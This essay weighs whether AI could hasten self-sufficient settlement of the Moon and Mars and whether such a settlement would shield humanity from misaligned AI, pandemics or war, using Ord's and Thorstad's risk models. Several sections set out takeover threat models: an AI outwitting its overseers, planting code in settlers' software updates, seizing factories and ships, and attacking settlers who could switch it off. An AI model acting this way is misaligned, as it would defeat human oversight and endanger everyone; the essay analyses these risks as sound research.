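The parts a factory can't yet make usually need the most specialised machinery, so closure gets harder as it approaches 100%. *Are self replicating machines feasible* treats near-complete closure of matter, energy and information as the most critical issue for self-replication. Alex Ellery, who hopes to build machines that can make most of their own parts, might at first import the electronics, motors and sensors from Earth as "vitamins", according to Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement*. Nobody has yet built a machine that reproduces itself from raw rock, even on Earth, where testing one would be much cheaper.

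Chips are a particular problem for a settlement that relies on AI. NASA's 1980 team allowed 7 tons for a chip plant, but today's most advanced chip-printing machines weigh well over 100 tonnes each. Metzger and colleagues would accept cruder chips at first. Those might be enough for a pump or a simple excavator, but a robot that can cope with surprises on Mars probably needs chips closer to the best on Earth. A settlement that replaced human workers with cleverer robots could therefore become more dependent on Earth for chips, at least until it could make such chips itself.

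The robots are also at an early stage. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, and production was doubling every six months. But the supply of high-precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, limits production to about 500,000 robots a year. On the recent trend, manufacturers would reach that limit around 2028, though Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise it.

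Binder argues that hardware is not what limits robots. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled work when something intelligent controls them. He also doesn't think cost will be a barrier. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. But his examples of what AI-controlled robots can do today are folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. Running a mine for years in abrasive dust, with no one nearby to repair the robots, is much harder.

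### What AI can't hurry

AI can't change how often Earth and Mars line up. Better engines could widen the launch windows or shorten the six-month trip, but someone would first have to build and test them. Ships can leave for the Moon far more often, which is one reason Musk gave for building there first, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026).

Hardware also takes years to test. Starship first reached orbit on its 14th launch in three years, with a heat shield that engineers had modified after inspecting a ship they recovered from the Indian Ocean, according to The New Indian Express' *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time*. On the next flight, SpaceX lost the booster after a low-fuel alarm cut short an engine burn, and it was still investigating the cause when IBTimes UK published *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*.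 AI can analyse flight data very quickly, but engineers still have to fly the rocket to collect them. Better simulations would reduce the number of tests, and laboratories can age some materials faster by heating them. But to learn whether a whole life-support system lasts ten years in Martian dust, people would have to run one for much of that time.

Pregnancy takes nine months and growing up takes about 20 years, and AI could not shorten either. It could help biologists learn more from experiments on mice, or help engineers design a rotating habitat if Martian gravity proved too weak for children.

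These limits mean that AI could bring the later dates forward by much more than the earliest ones. Suppose a seed lands on Mars in 2033 and doubles every year, reaching a million tonnes around 2047. Even if the settlers' first children are born in the mid-2030s, they won't be adults until the mid-2050s. That is only slightly earlier than 2060, the earliest defensible date without extra help from AI. But a programme that would otherwise take until 2100, because nobody would pay for enough ships, might also finish around 2060.

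### What SpaceX and its rivals have launched

SpaceX expects AI and space industry to grow together. It bought xAI, Musk's AI company, in early February 2026. On 11 February, Musk told xAI's staff that SpaceX would launch data centres into Earth orbit, adding 100 to 200 gigawatts of capacity a year and perhaps eventually a terawatt. To add even more, SpacePolicyOnline reports, factories on the Moon would build AI satellites and an electromagnetic launcher would throw them into deep space. The plan to send machines to Mars ahead of people is behind schedule. Musk had planned to send five Starships there without crews in 2026, but in February he said that work on a Mars city would begin in about five to seven years.

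Orbital computing has at least reached the licensing stage. On 25 November, the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million computing satellites, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*. Musk has promised a first launch in the last quarter of 2027. The licence's deadlines are later, 2033 for the first satellite and 2040 for the last, according to the investor site Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026).

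The hardware flown so far is tiny by comparison. The start-up Starcloud launched a single Nvidia processor in November 2025 and trained a small AI model on it. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite with four AI chips, together roughly equivalent to one data-centre server. The chips can run for only about 15 minutes before they have to cool down, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*. The satellite's solar panels supply about one kilowatt, while the computers on each of SpaceX's planned satellites would use 175 kilowatts on average.

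Others expect orbital computing to take longer than Musk does. Google estimates that it could become feasible around 2035 if launch prices, now $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, fall to about $200, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. Independent experts told CNBC that the technology needed about another decade of work. They were concerned about cooling, the cost of replacing outdated chips and sending large amounts of data back to Earth, according to the business site Inc. Russia.

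If orbital computing is profitable, it would give Starship the steady demand that the Mars plan lacks. Starship carried 26 large Starlink satellites on its November flight, according to The Vanguard USA. At that rate, launching a million satellites would take about 38,000 flights, and more if computing satellites were heavier. Those flights would make rockets cheaper and more reliable, but SpaceX could run the business without growing crops or raising children in space.

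More computing power could also bring dangerous AI sooner, which might leave settlers less time to use the cheaper transport they would get. By Live Trading News' figures, a million satellites would supply about 175 gigawatts, roughly three times the average power use of all the world's data centres in 2025.

### The interval between useful and dangerous AI

AI can help a settlement come first only if it can do the work before it becomes dangerous. If AI could design life-support systems and run a lunar mine, but could not outwit the people overseeing it or build much stronger successors, settlers could use the years before such successors appeared. A settlement built by transformative AI would not be a hedge against the AI transition, because nobody would need protection from a safe AI, and a misaligned one would already control the machines that made the settlers' air. Such a settlement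 might still reduce other risks later.

The interval would have to be long. Waiting for a launch window, flying to Mars and setting up a 100-tonne seed might take three years. If the seed then doubled every year, it would need about seven more years to reach the 10,000 tonnes that might keep a small outpost alive, or 13 to reach a million tonnes for a city. The total would be about 10 years for the outpost and 16 for the city, or about 16 and 30 if industry doubled every two years. Checking that children could grow up healthy would take at least 20 years in any case.

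One reason to expect a long interval is that mining and building may require less intelligence than taking over the world. Metzger and colleagues think lunar industry could become independent of Earth with robots at what the roboticist Hans Moravec called mouse level. These robots would learn from success and failure but would not understand other agents' intentions or reason abstractly. Moravec expected robots to reach mouse level by 2030 and human level by 2050.

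AI research might also slow down before it produces superintelligence, since Cunningham and colleagues found that it could not yet sustain its own acceleration. But 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that estimates from past research leave a good chance that it eventually could.

But AI has not developed in the order Moravec expected. He put abstract reasoning last, yet Binder notes that AI now produces original proofs on long-standing mathematical problems. Binder also reports that the US government briefly restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because AI models had become so good at hacking. Robots, meanwhile, are still at the stage of folding laundry. So some of the most dangerous skills have come before the ones settlers need most.

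Davidson and Hadshar give reasons to expect this to continue. Office work leaves plenty of records for training AI and takes place entirely on computers, while data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. They expect an industrial explosion to begin only after an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. If they are right, AI that could run a self-replicating industry would arrive after AI that could threaten everyone, so settlers could not use it before the threat arrived.

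Binder's view leaves a little more time. He argues that any AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, so capable robots would arrive soon after AGI. His forecast doesn't require AGI to become superintelligent. But he expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human minds within a few doublings of the economy, which would take only a few years at his growth rates.

Self-replicating industry could also end the interval. As long as a misaligned AI needs people to mine ore, repair power lines and make chips, people have some ability to stop it. Machines that could maintain a settlement without help from Earth could probably do this work for an AI without people. Davidson and Hadshar point out that many routes to an AI takeover involve control of new physical infrastructure.

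Human operators on Earth could reduce this danger by steering the lunar robots, since that requires only modest AI. But the industry would then depend on those operators as well as imported parts. To survive the loss of Earth, the settlers would have to take over the operators' work or give it to AI.

A gap of a few years between robots that could run a mine and dangerous AI seems plausible, but a gap of 16 years or more seems unlikely, perhaps one chance in five. The longer gap would require such robots by about 2030 and no dangerous AI until at least the mid-2040s, but the middle of the range for dangerous AI is in the 2030s. Help from AI therefore only slightly raises the chance that settlement comes first. In the earlier calculation, raising the chance of a self-sufficient settlement by 2050 from 5% to 16% added only one to four percentage points to that chance. This may overstate the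 benefit, because AI would help settlers most in the futures where it advanced fastest, which would also leave them the least time.

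## Would a settlement that came first protect anyone from AI?

A settlement that became self-sufficient before dangerous AI arrived would protect its people only if the AI could not reach them or had no reason to. Musk has reportedly known of this problem since 2012, when he talked with Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, at SpaceX's factory.

Published accounts differ on what Hassabis told Musk about AI and Mars. The biographer Walter Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, reports that Musk wanted to reach Mars to preserve human consciousness in case of a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Musk decided that Hassabis might be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep watch on its work. In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times report by Metz, Weise and colleagues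 (2023), Hassabis replied that the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. His reply in the newspaper's account is a reason to doubt that settling Mars would help, whereas in Isaacson's it is a reason to settle Mars sooner.

Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind whose fund also backed SpaceX, gave another account in a June 2025 interview. According to UnHerd (2025), he recalled Hassabis telling Musk "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars", after which Musk went quiet. Thiel claimed that Musk stopped believing in Mars in 2024. But Thiel described Mars more as a political refuge than as a hedge against extinction, and he named the "socialist" American government and "woke AI" as the pursuers.

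Musk's own statements don't fit Thiel's story well. In March 2023, Isaacson heard him speculate about how much time was left to build a Mars colony before AI destroyed civilisation on Earth. He apparently still thought a colony would help, more than a decade after Hassabis's warning. In May 2025, when he had supposedly lost faith, he told Fox News that colonising Mars was essential to civilisation's long-term survival.

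Musk doesn't seem to have denied the conversation or answered Thiel directly. In July 2026 he told a critic on X that he had "always known that dangers from Earth will also pose dangers to Mars", according to Basenor's *Musk on Mars* (2026), a post by a seller of Tesla accessories. That conflicts with the story that Hassabis's warning surprised him, but Hassabis could still have given the warning. Musk added that the difficulty of the trip reduces the danger. In October he said that humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could* (2026). The difficulty of the trip wouldn't protect settlers from a superintelligence they brought with them.

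### The case that AI would reach the settlers

In *The Precipice*, Ord calls disease, war and tyranny correlated risks, meaning that if one strikes Earth, it is somewhat more likely to strike other planets too. He considers misaligned AI "almost completely correlated". His only other example of a risk this correlated is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Matthew Rendall, a political scientist, quotes this passage in *Space settlement and the time of perils* and then disputes what Ord says about AI.

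The disagreement comes down to one number. Let $p$ be the chance that AI destroys everyone on Earth, and $q$ the chance that the settlement is lost too if that happens. The chance of losing everyone is then

$$P(\text{everyone lost}) = p\,q$$

Suppose $p$ is 10%, Ord's estimate for misaligned AI. If the two worlds faced equal and independent risks, $q$ would also be 10%, and the chance of losing both would be 1%. If $q$ is 95%, the chance of losing both is 9.5%, so the settlement lowers the risk by half a percentage point.

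Thorstad thinks $q$ is high. In *High risk, low reward*, he asks whether a superintelligence that had come to control all life on Earth would really be stymied by "a few stubborn Martian colonists". He doesn't describe a particular attack, and he allows that the colonists might hold out in some cases. He is arguing against the claim that settlement would soon reduce existential risk to a very low level, which would require colonists to survive much more than occasionally. His argument doesn't rule out a smaller benefit, since a settlement could be worth having as a hedge even if it usually failed.

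Thorstad also accepts that distance could protect people who had spread across many star systems. If nothing can travel faster than light, they might have years to prepare for a disaster that began elsewhere, as the astronomer Milan Ćirković has argued. But Thorstad expects that people would take many millennia to spread that far.

Within the Solar System, machines travel more easily than people. They don't need air, food or a way home, and engineers have been landing them on Mars since the 1970s. An AI that controlled Earth's factories and launch sites could send machines in the same ships used to build the settlement.

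A misaligned AI might not need ships to reach a settlement, because the settlers would rely on software for air and power. They would probably keep installing updates from Earth as long as they trusted the source, and a misaligned AI might have written some of them. Cutting the radio link afterwards would not remove code already running. Even a network with no outside connection isn't fully safe. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, got into control computers that weren't connected to the internet, probably on USB drives. SpaceX's plan also calls for running AI on Mars, so the settlement might already have a copy of the system the settlers feared.

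A settlement could also be a place where someone builds dangerous AI. One commenter on Rendall's essay argues that each new colony adds to the danger, because any of them could build something that destroyed the others, and nobody could police colonies scattered across the Galaxy. For the near future, the danger seems to depend mostly on how many people work on AI, not on how many places they work in, since a Mars town short of computer chips is unlikely to reach superintelligence before Earth's laboratories do. But an agreement to slow AI down would be harder for governments to enforce on another planet, and people who needed AI to keep their air breathable would have a strong reason to refuse it.

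Even a small risk of this kind could cancel the protection. Suppose again that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone on Earth, and that a settlement would survive one such disaster in ten. The settlement would then have a 1% chance of saving humanity. In the 90% of cases where Earth's own AI does not kill everyone there, a chance of about 1.1% that the settlers built an AI that destroyed both worlds would cancel that gain.

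### Rendall's case for isolation

Rendall points out that AI, computer viruses and diseases sent as recipes can spread as information only if someone receives them. He expects some settlers to leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and others because they want to preserve humanity from extinction. Many such groups would have good reason to cut contact with other worlds and enforce a ban on it.

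He doesn't expect the bans to work perfectly. Twentieth-century totalitarian states could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be extremely good at tricking settlers into tuning in. Some settlements might build a superintelligence of their own to keep the other one out. Others might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster and survive for a long time in Neolithic conditions. If there were enough settlements, most could fail and humanity would still have a long future.

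Physical attack is a separate danger. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist who opposes rapid expansion into space, compares a settled Solar System to the scattered islands of Polynesia "with hydrogen bombs". Rendall answers that a weapon that takes a long time to arrive matters less, because the target can prepare. Deudney also worries about giant lasers, whose beams could cross the inner Solar System in minutes. One commenter cites an estimate that lasers are effective only up to about one light-second against a target that can react. The Moon is slightly further than that from Earth, and Mars is about 180 light-seconds away at its closest.

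In the discussion below the essay, Rendall adds that attackers would have to project power across a huge distance against settlers who might see them coming. Scholars have long debated whether attack or defence has the advantage in war on Earth, and he thinks most of those who find the question useful favour defence.

He also doubts that anyone would bother to attack. Bolivia and Bhutan don't fight each other, he suggests, because they have hardly anything to do with each other. One theory is that South American states have fought so few wars because barriers such as the Amazon give them less to fight about, as well as making fighting harder. A government or AI would need "a strange set of motives" to set out to destroy a hermit settlement on another planet.

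Rendall argues that a few isolated settlements might survive a catastrophe that destroyed the rest. He doesn't conclude that people should settle space, because he accepts that doing so might create worse risks or spread enormous suffering.

### Distance, fragility and motive

The isolation argument works best against an AI that can only send messages. A killer probe needs no receiver, as one of Rendall's critics points out in the comments, and is much easier to send than a colony. Another critic says distance is a weak defence within the Solar System, because even today's spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years.

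Mars is much closer. If an AI took over Earth just before a launch window, settlers would have only the six months of the flight before anything arrived. If it took over just after one, it would have to wait for the next, giving them about 32 months in total, though better engines could shorten that. A delay this long is very useful against an epidemic that dies out on its own, but much less useful against an AI that can wait.

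Rendall compares the difficulty of war between planets to the difficulty of war between Europe and the Americas in the past. This comparison may weaken his argument, because the Atlantic protected the peoples of the Americas only until Europeans had ships that could cross it, and an AI that ruled Earth would have spacecraft that could reach the settlement from the start.

Wars on Earth are also a poor guide to a fight between a superintelligence and a town on Mars. Defenders on Earth can usually breathe the air, hide in the countryside and repair what they lose. Settlers on Mars would live in sealed buildings, and an attacker could use a supply ship as a weapon. A 100-tonne ship that hit the ground at 6 kilometres per second would release about as much energy as 430 tonnes of TNT, probably enough to destroy a compact settlement. Settlers could build underground or spread out, but they would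 have to do so before the attack, and they would also need a way to stop a ship that was not slowing down.

Two of Rendall's escape routes are also unavailable on Mars. Settlers couldn't give up modern technology and live in Neolithic conditions, because the air is unbreathable, and no other planet in the Solar System is enough like Earth. If they built a protective superintelligence instead, they would have to make it safe, which people on Earth would just have failed to do with more researchers and computers.

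The argument over motive is harder to resolve. One of Rendall's critics asks why an AI would kill the Sentinelese, an isolated people on an island in the Indian Ocean. If it killed them because it needed every resource for computing, it would have the same reason to attack a colony on Pluto. If it had no such need, it might leave them alone, and humanity would survive on Earth without any settlement. So a settlement prevents extinction only if the AI kills everyone on Earth but spares people elsewhere.

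It is unusual but possible for an AI to kill everyone on Earth and leave a settlement on Mars intact. The AI might make Earth uninhabitable as a side effect, for instance by covering the planet with factories that overheated it, and have no immediate use for Mars. It might also kill everyone on Earth and then stop working, because it had depended on people for repairs or because its goals no longer made sense.

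Settlers would also be more threatening than the Sentinelese. A self-sufficient city would have rockets, computers and engineers, and could one day build a rival AI. An AI that killed people on Earth to stop them from switching it off might attack the city for the same reason. A small, weak settlement would be less of a threat, but easier to destroy and less likely to last.

More settlements would help only if their fates were at least partly independent. Suppose each of ten settlements has a 10% chance of surviving. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one survives is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI can and will destroy them all, and that otherwise each has a 50% chance of surviving. Each settlement still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one survives is only about 20%. Rendall's hope that a minority would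 survive depends on the chances being independent, but most of what determines survival, such as the AI's goals and the quality of its rockets, would be the same for every settlement.

Another commenter argues, more persuasively, that settlement could protect people without anyone having to predict the threat. People spread over several worlds are harder to kill than people on one, whatever the danger is, whereas safety mechanisms have to work on AI systems whose nature nobody yet knows. If an AI could destroy every world regardless, no precaution would help, so it makes sense to prepare for the cases where precautions could work. This is a good reason not to dismiss settlement, but other precautions, such as bunkers, would also help in some of those cases and may be cheaper.

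### Five ways AI could go wrong

The dangers include a misaligned AI taking over the world and people using AI against each other. A settlement would protect much better against some dangers than others.

| What goes wrong | What a self-sufficient settlement adds | What a dependent settlement adds |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI takes over and expands into space | Very little, because the AI could reach the settlement and would want its energy and materials | Nothing lasting, because supplies stop even if no attack comes |
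| A misaligned AI takes over but stays on Earth | A lot, if the settlers don't threaten the AI and it isn't already in their computers | A few years of survival, unless the AI breaks down and the settlers can return |
| Someone releases a pandemic designed with AI | A lot, because settlers can refuse ships and never need another | Some, because settlers can wait for the disease to die out and then return |
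| States fight a war with AI weapons | A lot, if neither side attacks the settlement | Some, if the war ends and shipments resume before supplies run out |
| A dictatorship uses AI to hold power permanently | Some, if the settlement is politically independent and the regime can't reach it | Almost nothing, because the regime controls the supplies |

Earth and the Moon have plenty of material, so settlers could live on Mars for years or decades before an expanding AI went there for more. That delay would not save humanity unless the settlers used it to escape further or build an effective defence.

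The hedge would work best against a pandemic, because a pathogen has no aims and a six-month voyage is longer than the incubation period of most diseases. Thorstad doubts that scientists who could kill everyone on Earth would fail to get their pathogen to other planets. They might well succeed if they planned for it, but they would need an infected person or contaminated cargo on a ship that left before anyone noticed the outbreak. A slow disease is more worrying, since HIV can go unnoticed for years, and a designed virus that spread as easily as measles but caused no symptoms for that long could reach Mars before anyone on Earth fell ill.

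Even a dependent settlement could help in this case. One of Rendall's commenters argues that a colony makes civilisation more robust if its settlers can outlast a pandemic or nuclear winter and then return to Earth. They would need a working ship, enough propellant, a way to land without help from the ground and enough people to start again. But Earth would still have breathable air, soil and many abandoned tools, so starting again there would be easier than staying alive on Mars.

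War would probably leave survivors on Earth, so the main benefit of a settlement might be a faster recovery. According to Digital Trends, Musk wanted enough of a "seed" of civilisation elsewhere to shorten the dark ages after a third world war. A settlement would have to stay neutral to help with this, which could be difficult if it belonged to a country at war or to a company that launched that country's military satellites. If AI made the decisions, the war might also spread to the settlement before anyone there could declare neutrality.

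Permanent oppression of everyone under a dictatorship could also count as an existential catastrophe, even if the regime killed no one beyond Earth. An independent settlement would keep part of humanity free, and it could broadcast to people on Earth much as foreign radio stations once reached listeners under totalitarian rule. The regime would then have a motive to silence it. The settlement might itself become a dictatorship, since whoever controlled the air supply would have more power over the residents than most tyrants have had over their subjects.

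### How much depends on the AI's aims and reach

A rough calculation suggests that how much a settlement would protect against a takeover by misaligned AI depends most on whether the AI would stay on Earth. Suppose that 85% of the AIs that would destroy humanity on Earth would also expand into space, and that a self-sufficient settlement would survive 2% of takeovers by those AIs and 40% of takeovers by the rest. It would then survive about 8% of all takeovers, which would lower Ord's estimate of 10% to about 9.2%. If half of the AIs stayed on Earth, the settlement would survive 21% of takeovers, and the estimate would fall to 7.9%. With the original shares, doubling the chance of surviving an expanding AI from 2% to 4% would add less than two percentage points to the 8%.

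All of these inputs are guesses, and nobody has observed what a superintelligence would do after a takeover. The usual argument, which Bostrom helped to develop, is that most such AIs would expand because more energy and material would be useful for almost any goal. Anyone who accepts this argument should estimate that well under half would stay on Earth, though a higher estimate is reasonable for someone who thinks AIs are more likely to have narrow goals or to break down without human help.

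Even the lower result is large compared with the risk from natural disasters, which feature in most arguments for settlement. A reduction of 0.8 percentage points is about 80 times all the natural risk in Ord's table, which is 0.01 points. But a settlement would provide that reduction only if it came first, was self-sufficient and didn't build or import an AI that destroyed it.

A settlement would protect people more reliably from pandemics and wars in which people use AI as a tool than from a misaligned superintelligence, because the danger may then end on its own and nobody would have a reason to pursue the survivors. Against a misaligned superintelligence, it would help mainly if the AI could kill everyone on Earth but could not reach the settlement, or did not try to, even though SpaceX's ships would already be making the trip.

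## Does the end of the perilous period depend entirely on the AI transition?

Most of the plausible ways to end the time of perils depend on AI, but not all do. A settlement could hardly end the period alone. If the world survived the AI transition, a settlement could make it safer, or more dangerous if the settled worlds became rivals. How much AI or a settlement would have to achieve depends on how short the period must be and how far the risk must fall afterwards. Thorstad's model in *High risk, low reward* quantifies both.

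### How short and how safe

Thorstad starts with a simpler model from Ord, in which humanity faces the same extinction risk $r$ every century and each century it survives has value $v$. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is worth $fv$, whatever $r$ is, so a 10% cut is worth a tenth of the value of one century. When $r$ is higher, the same fractional cut removes more risk, but a later catastrophe is also more likely to wipe out the gain, and the two effects cancel.

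A settlement would keep protecting people in later centuries, but that helps less than one might expect. If $r$ would otherwise stay at 20% forever, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth only five ninths of a century, while cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45 centuries.

The time of perils hypothesis changes the sums. Suppose the risk is $r$ for $N$ centuries, including this one, and then falls to a post-peril risk of $r_l$ per century. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is

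$$V = fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{1-r_l}{r_l}\,v$$

The first term is the gain during the perilous centuries and never exceeds $fv$. Almost all the value is in the second term. With $r$ at 20% and $f$ at 10%, the action adds $fr$, or two percentage points, to the chance of surviving this century. People must then survive the other $N-1$ perilous centuries. If they do, they can expect $(1-r_l)/r_l$ safe centuries, which is 999 when the post-peril risk is 0.1%.

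The table gives the value of that 10% cut, from 20% to 18%, in centuries.

| Post-peril risk per century | Period lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

The text of Thorstad's preprint gives 160 centuries for a two-century perilous period with a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula give 16. A value of 160 corresponds to a post-peril risk of 0.01%.

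A long perilous period destroys the value of cutting risk now because humanity is unlikely to survive to the end of it. With a 20% risk in each century, the chance of surviving 50 centuries is about 1 in 70,000. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on surviving the weekend, while the second might as well enjoy the time left. Assuming that later centuries will be worth more doesn't help much. If the value of a century grew with the square of its number and the risk stayed at 20% forever, the cut in risk would still be worth only 4.5 times as much as the present century.

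The period ends, in the sense that matters here, only if something cuts the risk about two hundredfold, from 20% to 0.1%, within a century or two. Even a settlement's value as a hedge depends on this. The settlement in the previous section's rough calculation lowered the risk from AI by 0.8 percentage points. That reduction would be worth about eight centuries if the period ended with this century and the risk afterward were 0.1%, but only about four years if the period never ended.

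A safe AI transition would end the perilous period only if AI also reduced the other human-made risks. Ord's estimates for those risks add up to roughly 8.6% a century. If the risks stayed at that level after the transition, the 10% cut in risk would be worth less than a quarter of a century instead of 20 centuries.

### The argument Thorstad leaves out

Thorstad says in a footnote that he will not address the idea that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks. He thinks the questions it raises are too difficult to settle in one paper. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, had already limited his claim to arguments that don't appeal to AI. In a working paper that March, he called the time of perils hypothesis probably false. In the later paper, he concludes only that three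 arguments for it are inconclusive. His reasoning supports only this more modest verdict, since the AI argument he sets aside may be the strongest.

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between state risks and transition risks to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. Asteroid impacts are an example, because the total chance of a hit grows with every year of exposure. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from passing through a change and doesn't generally grow with the time the change takes. The arrival of powerful AI is perhaps the clearest example.

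Thorstad's model applies the same risk in every perilous century, which suits a state risk. If most of today's danger comes from a single transition, the perilous period can be short because humanity goes through that transition only once. Whether $N$, the number of perilous centuries, is 1 or 50 then depends largely on what kind of risk AI poses.

EA Forum goes further and infers that most existential risk must come from transitions because human activity causes most of it. This inference seems hasty, since nuclear war is a human-made danger that has lasted as long as the weapons have, and the ability to engineer a pandemic will remain after the first laboratory acquires it. A good AI transition would have to deal with these state risks as well as AI.

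There is a reason to think the end of the perilous period could depend entirely on the AI transition. An AI able to destroy every settlement in the Solar System would have to find people wherever they lived, defeat them, and probably run factories and spacecraft without human help. Aligned AI, which pursues the goals its makers intended, could presumably use the same abilities to detect new pathogens early, deflect asteroids and stop states from using their weapons. So the more confident someone is that no settlement could survive a hostile AI, the more they should expect an aligned one to end the perilous period. Thorstad's doubts that Martian colonists would survive a hostile AI therefore give some support to the hypothesis he is attacking.

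The inference has gaps, though. Destroying is usually easier than protecting, because a hostile AI needs only one success to defeat a guardian. An AI that could kill settlers by tampering with their air pumps might be unable to prevent a war on Earth. An AI that was able to keep the peace might also lack the authority to do so. If it does what its owner wants, it will disarm the owner's rivals but not the owner, and if several governments have such systems, none may be able to police the others. Finally, the guardian has to stay reliable. If there is a 1% chance per century that it fails disastrously or that someone corrupts it, the post-peril risk can't fall to 0.1%, however well it handles everything else.

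How much these gaps matter depends on how events unfold, and so does the value of a settlement.

### If disaster comes before AI can help

A pandemic or nuclear war might strike while AI is still too weak to prevent it. Spread evenly over the century, Ord's 8.6% comes to about 0.9% over the next ten years and 3% over the next 35. If capable AI arrives in the 2030s, such a catastrophe is unlikely to come first, unless weaker AI makes the years before then more dangerous than average. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that as AI systems skilled in hacking and virology spread, rogue actors will find it easier to cause a catastrophe.

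If a catastrophe comes before transformative AI, a settlement would contribute almost nothing, because the earliest defensible date for self-sufficiency is around 2060. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) conclude that it makes sense to prioritize speeding up space settlement when people can achieve it before both a catastrophe and a technological breakthrough. In this case, settlement would have to come before both the catastrophe and AI.

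According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, Bostrom considered the state risks of waiting for AI low compared with the transition risk of AI itself. The post also reports Kenzi Amodei's objection that if AI can't be the great filter, some other disaster might be, and it might still lie ahead of us. That would make an early disaster more likely than Ord's figures imply, but only modestly, since the rarity of intelligent life may explain the empty sky instead.

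Such a disaster need not kill everyone. Survivors on Earth might rebuild over a century or two and then face AI after all, which would extend the perilous period by the time spent rebuilding. A self-sufficient settlement, if one existed, might keep more of its industry than Earth, and people might next develop powerful AI there.

### If AI stalls or people halt it

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 20% chance that AGI, under its demanding definition, won't arrive this century. Research could run into a technical barrier, or governments could stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance. They don't propose a general halt, but repeated sabotage might hold back the most powerful systems for a long time.

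An agreed halt to AI development turns the danger from a transition risk into a state risk, because a government or company could break the agreement in any year. If the chance of that were 0.5% a year, the halt would have about a 39% chance of failing within a century. A technical barrier would be safer in this respect, since nobody could cheat, although somebody might eventually find a way round it.

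Without AI, something else has to reduce the risk two-hundredfold. Sagan and Ord put their hope in wisdom, and Ord describes humanity as an adolescent that may acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad argues that if a country with 5% of the world's people came to care about everyone in the world, it would have at most 20 times as much reason to reduce existential risk as before. He says many countries are that large. Only India and China are, but the argument is much the same for the United States, which has about 4%. Even if this extra reason led to a twentyfold fall in risk, the remaining risk would be 1% a century. Thorstad also doubts that impatient voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

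Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument from 2020 is more detailed. In his model, the risk at time $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \delta\, C_t^{\varepsilon} H_t^{-\beta}$$

so it rises with consumption, $C_t$, and falls with the output of safety work, $H_t$. The constants $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ set how strongly each affects the risk. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they move workers and researchers into safety. Under some conditions the risk then falls exponentially towards zero, and humanity has a real chance of lasting billions of years.

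Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but he notes that most pessimists worry about new technology, not consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous. Technology that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also send one towards it, and Ord is among those who think research on deflection might do more harm than good. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but each country would prefer to leave the cost to others. Even if his model is right, the risk may rise for several centuries before it falls. If the risk were 20% per century, humanity would have a one-in-three chance of surviving five centuries.

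Space settlement is the remaining candidate for ending the perilous period. Ćirković (2019) makes the strongest case for it in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, where he argues that Earth's biosphere is a single system and so more fragile than several would be. He grants that refuges and food stockpiles on Earth would help, but thinks people could carry out many such measures more efficiently in space. He expects that, without extensive space technology, natural disasters will end humanity after a "minuscule fraction" of the time Earth will stay habitable.

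His own figures are less pessimistic. He cites a probability of about one in 100 million per year for an asteroid impact that causes extinction, which implies an average wait of 100 million years, perhaps a tenth of Earth's habitable future. Ord's estimate for all natural risks implies a wait of about a million years, which is indeed a tiny fraction of that future. But natural risks that low don't explain why the present century is perilous.

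Ćirković argues that the distance between stars would protect humanity from human-made dangers, but Thorstad replies that this protection would come too late. A ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light would need more than 400 years to reach even the nearest star. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting two millennia.

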